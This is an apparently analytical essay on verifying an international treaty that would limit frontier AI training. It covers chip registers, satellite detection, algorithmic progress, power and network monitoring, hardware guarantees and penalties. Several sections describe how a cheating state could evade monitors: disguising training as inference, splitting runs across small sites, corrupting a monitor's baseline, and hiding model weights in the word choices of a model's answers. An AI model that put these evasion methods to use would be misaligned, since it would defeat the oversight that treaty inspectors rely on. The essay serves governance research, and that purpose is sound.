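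Packaging and memory plants are probably the best places to count AI chips. Four designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used over 90% of the world's supply of both in 2025, measured by value, but only about 12% of the world's advanced processors, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints*. Most of the other processors go into products such as phones. An inspector at a processor factory would therefore have to pick out AI chips from a much larger number of other products, while most of what these packaging lines handle is AI chips.

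Uranium enrichment never had a bottleneck like the one in chipmaking. Pakistan and Iran built centrifuge plants partly from parts they had quietly bought abroad. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today. If chip tracking failed, governments could still halt production, because few plants would have to stop.

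Inspectors could not count all of China's new AI chips by watching factories in Taiwan and South Korea, because China also makes its own. They would need Chinese permission to watch the factories in China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed, though the real performance of Huawei's chips may be lower.

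### Tracing the chips already sold

A register of new chips would miss the ones people already own, which Barnett considers much harder to track. Using estimates from Epoch AI, Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips have a known corporate owner. Epoch AI attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners, and the last 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of this remainder, but that around a million chips would still be unaccounted for. (Epoch AI measures ownership in H100-equivalents, so these "chips" are probably units of computing capacity.)

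Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* relies on company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports, and doesn't cover where the chips are. A company based in one country may keep its chips in another, so knowing who owns a chip isn't enough to locate it. A treaty on AI chips would need a physical count, just as an IAEA inspector would not accept a mining company's accounts as proof of where its uranium was.

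The ownership estimates also leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing capacity. Trade statistics give one clue. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded exports of only $0.6 billion.

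Another way to check a country's total is to compare supply with demand. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes one estimate of each for China. One researcher added up shipments, smuggling, domestic production and rented access to Western data centres, and got 2.7 million H100-equivalents. Another estimated how much computing Chinese users need and got 2.8 million. The totals are close for such rough estimates, although the second researcher admits that their errors may have cancelled out. Even so, a gap of 100,000 is far too large for a treaty, because 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed could repeat GPT-5's training in less than three weeks.

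Counting AI chips will also become harder if governments wait. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If the untraced share stayed the same, the untraced computing power sold each quarter would be roughly six times larger in two years.

### What satellites can see

Large data centres are easy to spot in satellite images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish them from warehouses and factories: outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Analysts can also estimate a site's power from its cooling fans. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, which implied about 210 megawatts (MW) of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document. The largest sites take about two years to build,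 which leaves plenty of time to find them by satellite.

By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Koopmanschap and Barten had used a figure of 15%. Outsiders can evidently find a lot using public documents and commercial images, but most of the sites in the database are in the United States, where local governments often publish building permits and the owners have little reason to hide them.

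The visible signs fade as a site gets smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten worked out what would be left at three sizes.

| Size (H100-equivalents) | Power | Cooling | What it could be confused with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled units, unusual on a building this small | Between 335 and 1,325 ordinary data centres worldwide |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
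| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container | Millions of businesses in the United States alone |

They conclude that facilities nobody is trying to hide are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that detection is much worse below that size.

This boundary rests on a single open-source analysis, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. Joshua Clymer built a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. It identified every site above 10 MW in his sample and missed every smaller one, but the sample included only four smaller sites. Intelligence agencies might do much better with sharper images and informants.

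Other evidence suggests that public methods may not be able to detect data centres as small as 10 MW. Epoch AI says that its database can miss those below 100 MW. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings with no distinctive features. Some standard Amazon data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can house tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips.

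Recognising a data centre in a photograph is also easier than searching a whole country for one. Suppose a program spots every site above 10 MW but wrongly flags one ordinary building in a thousand. In a country with a million large buildings, it would raise about a thousand false alarms. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, no country has to accept more than 20 surprise inspections a year, so inspectors would need other clues to decide where to go. Electricity records could help, but inspectors would need the utility's cooperation to get them, and many factories also use a steady 10 MW.

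A government trying to hide a site could disguise or suppress many of these signs. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. A project that large needs many builders, engineers and suppliers, any of whom might talk. A defector exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme in detail when other governments had no right to inspect it. Protecting whistleblowers may therefore help an AI agreement as much as better satellites would.

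### How many chips does a secret run need?

The compute threshold determines whether it is enough to find sites of 10,000 chips. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, or about 4 × 10^14 operations a second each, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about three days. The table gives the time for other numbers of chips and larger runs.

| Chips | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
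| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 1 month | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 9.5 months | 8 years | 79 years |
| 100 | 9.5 months | 8 years | 79 years | 790 years |

These times could be about half as long, because most frontier developers now train with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 can process twice as fast.

A strict threshold therefore requires inspectors to find much smaller sites than a loose one does. Satellites could help enforce the loosest of the proposed bans, but they would be almost useless for the strictest, because 80 chips, enough to break it within a year, would fit in a shipping container. Enforcing that ban would require knowing where nearly every chip was.

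A violator could also divide a run among several sites. Ten sites with 1,000 chips each could do roughly the work of one site with 10,000, minus whatever they lost to slow connections, and each would be too small for satellites to detect reliably. Scher and Thiergart expect cheating governments to try something like this if large runs become illegal. This is one reason they would rely mainly on tracking chips from the factory and secondarily on searching for secret data centres.

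### Better algorithms need fewer chips

Researchers use the term algorithmic progress for improvements in model design, training methods and data that reduce the computation a given capability requires. If that computation, C, falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years a developer needs

C(t) = C(0) / g^t

Scher and colleagues used a common estimate of g, about three. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates that roughly agree with it, in which the required computation halves every six to eight months. One comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which compares the prices of running open models of equal ability over time and subtracts the effect of cheaper hardware. This measures how efficiently models run, but a treaty would depend more on how efficiently they can be trained.

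At a threefold reduction each year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 27 in three years. A capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would then take 3.7 × 10^23, and a developer who now needs 10,000 chips for a month would need about 370. A hidden stock of chips also becomes more useful without growing. A stock of 1,000 chips that takes 9.5 months to reach the capability today would take 11 days three years from now.

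*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that efficiency improved about 2.1-fold a year between 2012 and 2023, rather than threefold. An earlier study by Ho and colleagues had found 2.83-fold. The newer estimate combines other published results with the team's own experiments. They trained small language models, removed recent innovations to measure how much more computation the models needed without them, and compared modern designs with the LSTM, an older kind of neural network.

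Most of the improvement came from switching from LSTMs to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and from better balancing a model's size with the amount of data it trains on. The benefit of both changes depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of less than 100-fold over the whole period for small runs, compared with 3,360-fold for runs at the scale of 2023.

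This suggests that small secret runs benefit less from new methods than large ones, which seems encouraging for a treaty. Gundlach and colleagues also think limits on computation may slow algorithmic progress, since some improvements are visible only in large runs. But the "small" runs in this comparison used roughly 10^15 or 10^16 FLOP, at least a hundred million times less than the strictest proposed ban allows. An illegal run of 10^24 FLOP would be large enough to get the full benefit of the transformer.

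The result does make it risky to assume that past rates will continue. A developer can switch to transformers only once, and the next improvement of that size may come next year or not for decades.

Newer estimates vary widely:

- Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds about 1.6-fold a year when the data and the size of the model stay the same.
- Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combines four estimates and gets about 2.5-fold, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. He gives most weight to the efficiency of running models.
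- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold, from a 2024 study.
- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds a median of about tenfold by comparing individual models directly, but describes the method as quite unreliable. Its estimates run from 2 to 400.
- Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, also guesses about tenfold, and is 80% confident that the true figure is between 2 and 50.
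- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looks at how quickly later models match an ability that an earlier model has already reached.

The next table applies several of these rates to the run that takes 10,000 chips a month today.

| Source of the estimate | Yearly fall in computation | Fall over three years | Chips needed for a one-month run |
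|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | 4-fold | 2,400 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 9-fold | 1,100 |
| Tadepalli | 2.5-fold | 16-fold | 630 |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3-fold | 27-fold | 370 |
| Ho, at Epoch AI | 10-fold | 1,000-fold | 10 |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 216,000-fold | Less than 1 |

The last row is a good reason not to extend a catch-up rate over three years, because it implies that one chip could do in a month what takes 10,000 today. Nothing in the field's record suggests progress that fast. Threefold is a reasonable planning assumption, but a careful negotiator would also prepare for tenfold. Even at the slowest rate in the table, the run would need only 2,400 chips after three years, well below the size at which satellites reliably find a site.

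Part of the disagreement is about data. Ho argues that much of the progress comes from better training data, including text written by other AI models. In distillation, a related technique, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and took 3% as much computation to train.

Distillation would create a problem for any compute threshold. A government that already had a powerful model could train a smaller copy of it in a run well below the limit, and the computation used to train the original would not count toward that limit. An agreement would be easier to enforce if it started before anyone had trained the models it was meant to prevent.

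Barnett classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. Governments can dismantle the chips they find, but they can't make researchers forget a training method. Suppose an agreement banned training runs above 10^25 FLOP and relied on satellites to find any site that could complete one in a month. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, training an equally capable model would take 1/27 of the compute three years later, so the satellites would have to find sites of about 370 chips to give the same protection. Satellites can't find sites that small, so inspectors would need an accurate register of chips from the start.

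## Could inspectors tell what known AI chips are being used for?

A complete register would show inspectors where every chip was, but not what it was computing. The same H100 chip can be used to answer customers' questions in the afternoon and train a new model overnight. Almost any agreement would allow inference (running a finished model to produce answers), so inspectors would have to tell legal from illegal work on identical chips in the same building.

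Watching the computation directly would show inspectors what the chips are being used for, but few owners would let a rival do that. A model consists of numbers that fit on a handful of disks, and anyone who copies them has the model. The training code and data are nearly as sensitive. The conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe is unusually severe here, because an inspector who saw everything could give a rival what it needs to catch up.

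### Six layers of evidence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into separate questions. For declared chips, inspectors must find out whether the owner did the work it declared, whether that work obeyed the rules, and whether the chips did anything else. A cheat will exploit whichever question inspectors are least able to answer. The paper proposes six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle answer all the questions.

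| Layer | What it could show | What the inspector learns | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Which code and data the chip ran | Only a verdict, if the features work | Make chips that a state can't hack |
| Taps on network cables | Whether traffic matches the declared work | Coded fingerprints of the traffic | Build the taps and a trusted place to analyse the data |
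| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the chips did unexplained work | When and how hard the chips worked | Test them on real clusters and protect them from tampering |
| Whistleblower programmes | False declarations, secret projects | Whatever an employee reports | Set up safe channels and legal protection |
| Interviews | Contradictions between employees | Whatever employees say | Agree on access to staff |
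| Intelligence agencies | Any kind of violation | Potentially a great deal | Find ways to share evidence without exposing sources |

Governments could start using the last three layers fairly quickly, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart also judged that most methods need years of research, although physical access to data centres can often make up for missing technology.

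### Rerunning parts of a declared training run

The most direct check on a declaration is to repeat some of the work:

1. During training, the developer saves snapshots of the model and a record of the data used at each step. It gives inspectors a hash of each item, a short code that changes if anyone alters the item but doesn't reveal its contents.
2. Inspectors choose steps at random.
3. A computer that both sides trust starts from the saved snapshot, repeats those steps and checks that it gets the recorded result.

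Repeating a whole training run would take as much computation as the original and might prove nothing. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that two honestly conducted runs with different random starting points produce different, equally valid models. However, repeating a few steps from a recorded starting point gives the same result apart from tiny rounding differences.

Inspectors need surprisingly few samples. If a developer falsified a share p of its steps and inspectors checked k of them, the chance of catching at least one false step is

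1 − (1 − p)^k

With 300 checks, inspectors would have a 95% chance of catching a developer that falsified 1% of its steps, but only a 3% chance if it falsified 0.01%. The low chance may be acceptable, since 0.01% of a 10^25 FLOP run is far too little to violate even the strictest proposed ban.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, built a working system of this kind to help machine-learning researchers trust each other's results. It records a fingerprint of the model at every update and replays a random selection of updates. They tested it on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the largest, it added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use. The system can keep the training technique private, but it assumes that the developer can't tamper with the disguised program that signs the records. This assumption, though reasonable for a graduate student,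 is risky to make about a government.

Inspectors can also rerun inference, but chips may add the same numbers in different orders and get slightly different answers because of rounding. A cheat could use this to excuse small discrepancies. *DiFR* (2025) offers one solution, a statistical test of whether the differences are small enough to be ordinary noise. Cankaya found in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) that most of the noise can be eliminated. Except with a few software routines, repeated runs matched to the last bit when they used the same chip type, software, number format and number of requests processed together. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduced the exact results of several types of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor. If the chips' owner records these settings, inspectors can check for an exact match instead of judging whether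 a difference is noise.

The trusted computer is the hardest part to supply, because it has to hold the model, code and data. Each government would need to be sure that the machine wouldn't leak its secrets or produce a faked result, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Baker and colleagues suggest physically securing the computer so that only a verdict can leave. Another option is Confidential Computing, a chip feature that runs only a program both sides have approved and hides the data from everyone. The UK AI Security Institute has tried using it for confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy-technology group. The trial involved willing partners, and Baker and colleagues expect existing versions of Confidential Computing to be hackable.

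### Measuring power

Rerunning samples can show that an owner did the work it declared, but the chips may have done other work as well. Since every operation uses energy, inspectors could compare a data centre's electricity use with what the declared work should need.

Measuring power draw would not work well alone, because the energy needed per operation varies too much. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured it on Nvidia A100 chips. In a common 16-bit format, an operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on which numbers the chip multiplied. An inspector has to allow an honest owner the higher figure. A cheat who did the declared work at the lower figure would have 1.09 picojoules left over per operation. That could cover two hidden operations in a simpler 8-bit format, which can use as little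 as 0.51 picojoules each.

In the worst case, a power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the chip could do in its declared format. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work could use a simpler format, in which the chip runs faster. Kimpson and colleagues constructed a schedule that hid at least 41%. If inspectors could rerun the declared work under known conditions, and the owner accepted further restrictions, the upper limit on hidden work fell to 5.9%.

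Whether 5.9% is good enough depends on the compute threshold. If the same share applied to 10,000 H100s, the hidden work could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 20 days but would need more than 50 years to reach 10^27. Power accounting could therefore support a ban on training above 10^27 FLOP much better than a ban on training above 10^24.

### Recognising the pattern of training

Inspectors can also look at how power use changes from moment to moment. During training, a chip regularly pauses its heaviest work to update the model, which causes a brief dip in power use that doesn't occur during inference. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, their program distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, including on models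 not used to develop it.

They then tried to fool the program. The best disguise changed only a small part of the model and scattered the updates among ordinary inference. The program caught this 48 to 88% of the time, depending on the model, and at least 98% of the time after they added a rule to look for the dip. The four disguises they tried made training 28 to 69% slower.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reversed the approach. The inspector records the chip's power pattern during its declared work and raises an alarm when the pattern changes, so nobody has to guess in advance how a cheat might disguise training. On one H200, the monitor caught all 188 hidden training episodes, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

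One false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 27,000 a day in a data centre with 10,000 chips. Inspectors would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips changing together, a method Kimpson did not test. The owner could also sabotage the reference recording. When Kimpson slipped 18 samples of training into the 340 that set the alarm level, the monitor completely missed the disguise that was hardest to detect. Inspectors would therefore need to supervise the recording and later test the monitor with training they arranged themselves.

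A power meter on a whole building would be easier to install than one on every chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a building meter that detects training by the roughly once-a-second rhythm of thousands of chips working together. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training, with false alarms 1% of the time. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but over a full day the meter still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way. Small-scale tests suggested that this disguise would require 93 to 267% more computation. The results are encouraging, but nobody has yet repeated them on a real data centre, and other work with a similar rhythm can set off the alarm.

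### Watching and limiting the network

Hidden work is of little use if its results can't leave the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would hash all data passing between a data centre and the outside world. The inspector would keep only the hashes, but could later pick some at random and require the owner to send the original data to a secure facility for checking. Optical splitters would let each side monitor the other's equipment without interfering with it.

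The device exists only as a design, although Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months. They also found a serious gap. A cheat could hide information in the choice between almost equally likely words in a model's answers. In the worst case, a cheat with a cluster of 200,000 chips could smuggle out a one-terabyte model this way in under three days. Exact rerunning, as Cankaya demonstrated, would close much of the gap.

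Scher and Thiergart favour restricting the network so that large training runs become impractical. Inspectors would divide the chips into groups of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry answers to customers but not the huge updates that groups must exchange when they train together. Inspectors would need to see the cables but no code, and the equipment would need only minor changes. However, a single group of 128 H100s running at 40% of their peak could reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven months.

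### Security features on the chip

Some AI chips already have secure boot, which prevents them from starting without approved system software. That software could log what the chip does and sign the log with a secret key. Baker and colleagues think this method could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any verification layer, while revealing very little to the inspector.

But governments would have to trust the manufacturer. China would worry about hidden functions in American chips, and the United States would worry about Huawei's. A state that extracted a chip's secret key could also forge its logs. Scher and Thiergart suggest adding a separate secure processor to existing chips, in a case that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. In 2024 they thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still lists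 on-chip metering and cryptographic proof of lawful training among the tools that don't exist in a form governments could rely on.

### Inspectors, cameras and staff

With existing technology, inspectors and cameras can count chips, check the cables and make sure nobody removes equipment, but a person standing beside a server can't see what it is computing. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore propose that owners switch off any chips that no method can verify, and that inspectors check that the chips stay off. This is the most certain check available, but it is expensive for the owner, who would have a good reason to accept monitoring instead.

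Employees may know what sensors miss, but Baker and colleagues warn that interviews and whistleblower programmes work less well when few people are involved and those people are loyal. These methods therefore suit a large company better than a small team of trusted officials. Paying whistleblowers may help. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement might also need to offer asylum to the whistleblower's family.

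### What a limit on training would miss

Scher and Thiergart concentrated on pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, but warned that agreements may later have to cover the stages after it. One of these is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the developer adjusts it to favour the attempts that scored well. Much of the computation goes into producing the attempts, which is inference. On a power meter, reinforcement learning could therefore resemble the disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp had the most trouble detecting. Their recordings did not include reinforcement learning.

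A government can also get more from a model without training it further, by letting it reason for longer or running many copies. Limiting that would require inspectors to know what the model was working on. Scher suggests automatically filtering users' requests and the model's answers, as many AI companies already do to detect misuse. Adding forbidden subjects to the filter would be fairly easy, but proving to a foreign inspector that it covered every chip would be much harder.

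Research ideas are even harder to control. Some proposals would ban large training runs and also research into better algorithms. But Scher cites an estimate that about half the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100s to develop. Even the strictest draft treaty, which Scher helped write, would not require anyone to declare a cluster that small.

Scher lists 28 ways to check or support a research ban but leaves open exactly what it would forbid. For secret projects, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies look most effective. For known AI companies, one option is an AI system that reads all their code and reports only suspected violations. Another is full-time auditors, like the inspectors that American regulators have stationed at every nuclear power plant since 1978.

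Perhaps the most useful idea is for inspectors to examine the methods used in every training run on the large declared clusters. A secret team might discover a better algorithm on a few chips, but it couldn't use the algorithm on those clusters without showing it to inspectors. The check would fail if the team had enough undeclared chips for the full run. It would also be less useful once AI systems could do most of the research, because a secret project would then need few human experts who might reveal it.

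### Privacy and scientific freedom

Several items on Scher's list would be alarming in ordinary academic life, including monitoring software on researchers' computers, secure offices without personal phones, sting operations, and government review of papers before publication. Scher acknowledges that governments could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that even well-meaning officials could do damage by applying the rules badly.

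The United States already restricts some research. Its law has treated nuclear weapon designs as secret by default since 1946, and the government can block publication of patents that affect national security. But AI researchers often work in public, and the same method may improve both a medical model and a dangerous one. It is also hard to predict what research will lead to, so cautious reviewers would probably block a lot of harmless work.

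Automatic screening would expose less private information than human inspectors would, but somebody would still decide what it searched for. Baker and colleagues suggest confining verification to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Both safeguards are sensible for monitoring data centres, but verification of a research ban can't be confined to large-scale computing, because important experiments need so few chips. The case for such a ban therefore has to be much stronger than the case for limiting large training runs.

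### Would the evidence justify a penalty?

Baker and colleagues accept that inspectors will never be completely certain, and mention 90% confidence as a level that might be enough. A single alarm would often fall short of that. Suppose one data centre in 50 is cheating, and a monitor catches 96% of cheats and wrongly flags 1% of honest sites. The chance that a flagged site is really cheating is

(0.02 × 0.96) / (0.02 × 0.96 + 0.98 × 0.01) = 66%

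If a second, independent test of the same quality also flagged the site, the probability would rise above 99%. Two meters on the same cable might not be independent, because both could react to the same harmless program.

The accused government could also offer an innocent explanation. An alarm from Kimpson's monitor shows only that a chip did something undeclared, which might be a mistake or an urgent repair. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to an investigation but doesn't itself prove a violation. Inspectors would then have to decide whether a company had acted alone. Baker and colleagues propose requiring governments to report violations on their own territory, so that a failure to report would suggest the government was involved.

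They recommend responding to ambiguous evidence in stages. Inspectors would first ask for an explanation, then investigate, demand closer monitoring, and require the data centre to pause. Partial penalties could follow. This staged approach would work well with rerun samples, because a government that disputed the result could ask a third country to repeat the calculation. Evidence from spies is harder to use, because the accuser may not be able to reveal how the evidence was obtained.

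With good access, inspectors could probably establish with high confidence that a declared data centre was not carrying out a run of 10^27 FLOP. They could offer much less assurance about runs of 10^24 FLOP, and very little about small experiments. A power alarm alone would justify a demand for access or a temporary pause, but not a serious penalty that the accused state disputed.

Refusing that demand could itself be a violation, and a refusal would be far easier to prove than a secret training run. The IAEA used similar reasoning in 1993, when it reported North Korea to the Security Council after the country refused it access. To stop rivals from abusing the rule, an agreement would have to limit how often they could demand access, and it would have to protect the secrets of a state that granted it.

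## Could a penalty reach a major power in time?

If inspectors have proof of a secret training run, or a government has refused to let them look, the other members have to act before the run finishes. A violator's breakout time is how long it needs to reach a forbidden capability after it starts breaking the rules. The response time is how long the other members take to discover the breach, agree that it happened and impose a penalty that works. If the response time is longer than the breakout time, members can punish the violator only after it has the capability.

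### How long a violator needs

Breakout time depends mainly on what the violator already has.

| Starting point | Remaining work | Shortest likely time |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in a working data centre | Train the model | One month for 10^25 FLOP on 10,000 H100s |
| AI chips but nowhere to run them | Build a data centre, then train | Five months |
| No AI chips or chip factories anywhere | Rebuild the supply chain first | A decade or more |

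*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. The fastest planned one-gigawatt site, enough for roughly a million H100-equivalents, should take 12 months. Scher and colleagues' guess of a decade applies to a world that had scrapped its AI chips and the factories that make them. They decided against proposing such a step because people would also lose today's AI services.

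A major power would start from the first row, because any agreement that let people keep using AI would leave most of that country's chips running.

The deadlines in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty allow about six days in total for an explanation and for opening a suspected site. If members also adopted the 30-day countdown from the Iran deal's snapback, a penalty would start about five weeks after the first complaint. A one-month training run would be over by then, even if the complaint came on its first day. If the violator still had to build a data centre, the other members would have months to spare. An agreement should therefore treat undeclared construction, or chips that disappear from a register, as a breach in itself.

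### Why late penalties fail

Once the model exists, other governments can't undo that, and its owner may be too powerful to punish. In the earlier deterrence example, a government stood to gain 10 from a breach and expected to lose 21.6 if a response was likely, but only 5.4 if it was unlikely. Finishing the model before anyone noticed could make a response unlikely, and the expected loss would then be smaller than the gain.

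Nuclear deterrence avoids this problem because the victim of an attack can still hit back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the difference in a formula. A state will launch a first strike only if the prize is worth more than

V = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons, D is the damage if it doesn't, and I is the cost of the attempt. With I = 1 and D = 100, a strike that is 90% likely to succeed is worthwhile if the prize exceeds about 12. If the strike is only 10% likely to succeed, the prize must exceed 910. In the paper's model of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches people at most cognitive tasks, the winner dominates the loser completely. The loser has no second strike, so the threat of later punishment has no deterrent effect.

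The assumption that superintelligence would bring world domination is extreme, and Wildeford and Delaney doubt it in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. They argue that progress might stay gradual, a rival a few months behind could steal the leading model, and well-protected nuclear forces would still deter an attack. If they are right, a late penalty could still outweigh what the violator gained.

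A low compute threshold also gives the other parties more time to respond. A violator with 10,000 hidden H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in about three days but would need eight years to reach 10^27. If the real danger started near 10^27, the other parties could respond slowly to a breach of the low threshold and still be in time, though better algorithms would shorten the eight years considerably. This is a good argument for a low threshold, although compliance with one is much harder to verify.

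### Economic sanctions

Governments can announce sanctions within days, but sanctions rarely change a policy that fast. *A Meta-Analysis of Determinants of Success and Failure of Economic Sanctions* (Demena and van Bergeijk, 2025) combined 334 estimates from 37 studies. It found that a government imposing sanctions is more likely to get at least part of what it demands when it and the target country traded heavily beforehand, when they were on good terms, and when the sanctions are short.

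The United States and China trade a great deal but are rivals, so these findings lead to opposite predictions for them. Heavy trade also means sanctions hurt the country imposing them, which makes the threat less believable.

The evidence is weaker than one would expect from the number of estimates. Demena and van Bergeijk found that published studies overstate all three effects. The simple average for trade was slightly negative and became positive only after their statistical adjustments. Because sanctions end early when they work and continue when they fail, the result on duration doesn't show that a government under sanctions gives in within months. Iran, for example, accepted limits on its nuclear programme about nine years after the first UN sanctions.

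Sanctions are therefore a poor way to interrupt a training run. They are better suited to later goals, such as making a government surrender chips or readmit inspectors. The prospect of years of sanctions could also deter a government that expected only a modest gain from cheating.

### Refusing to sell chips

A violator that couldn't buy advanced chips or the machines to make them would fall steadily behind countries that could. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

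But an embargo leaves the violator with the chips it has. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about a month on 100,000 H100s, which is 4 or 5% of China's estimated stock. Smuggling and Huawei's chip production weaken the penalty further. Smuggling may have supplied about a third of China's computing capacity despite American export controls. The controls have probably made computing scarcer and more expensive in China, but they haven't prevented China from training large models.

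The United States also can't threaten to cut off China's supply of its best chips, because it already withholds them. It would first have to sell them as a reward for joining the treaty, and each sale would add to the stock that China could misuse later. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a compromise in which countries that suppliers wouldn't trust with ordinary chips buy chips with restricted networking, which are hard to combine for a large training run.

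### Chips that need a rival's permission

A penalty would take effect much sooner if it were built into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a security processor that shares a tamper-proof case with the AI chip. The processor can report what the chip is doing or stop it from breaking a set of rules. If those rules required a licence that expired every few weeks, other governments could halt a violator's chips by declining to renew it. Scher and colleagues also mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's data centres, but leave them out of their draft.

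Neither country would trust a device that the other had designed. Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that each chip could carry two security processors, one from each bloc, and lock itself if their outputs differed. A secret flaw in one processor would then be of little use without a matching flaw in the other. The case could also have two layers, one from each bloc.

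Aarne and Petrie would also have inspectors test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If a cheat slipped 1,000 doctored devices into production, the chance of catching at least one would be

1 − 0.999^1000 = 63%

If 10,000 devices are doctored, enough for a serious training run, the chance that sampling detects the tampering is above 99.9%. But stealing a powerful model might take only one doctored device, which sampling would almost certainly miss.

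It is harder to decide who should hold the keys that control the chips. If a chip needs both countries' approval to keep running, either country can switch off the other's AI during a dispute over trade or Taiwan, including the systems that hospitals and banks use. If both must agree before a chip shuts down, a violator will refuse. Giving a third country a key and requiring any two of the three to agree would solve this in theory, but the third country would have enormous power and face heavy pressure from both sides.

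A milder penalty would reduce the danger. The device could slow the connections between chips but let each chip keep serving ordinary users. A government might tolerate that for a few weeks while it disputed the accusation.

Aarne and Petrie think a basic version of the system could spread fairly quickly but a trustworthy one would take longer. Millions of existing chips lack the hardware, and a violator would use those. Members would have to register, retrofit or retire these chips before this penalty could stop a determined state.

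### Resuming the race

The other members could also respond to a breach by training large models again. This threat is credible because they would need nobody's permission, and a government that feared falling behind would want to resume training anyway. But resuming would bring back the danger the treaty was meant to reduce, and it would work only if the other members could still catch up.

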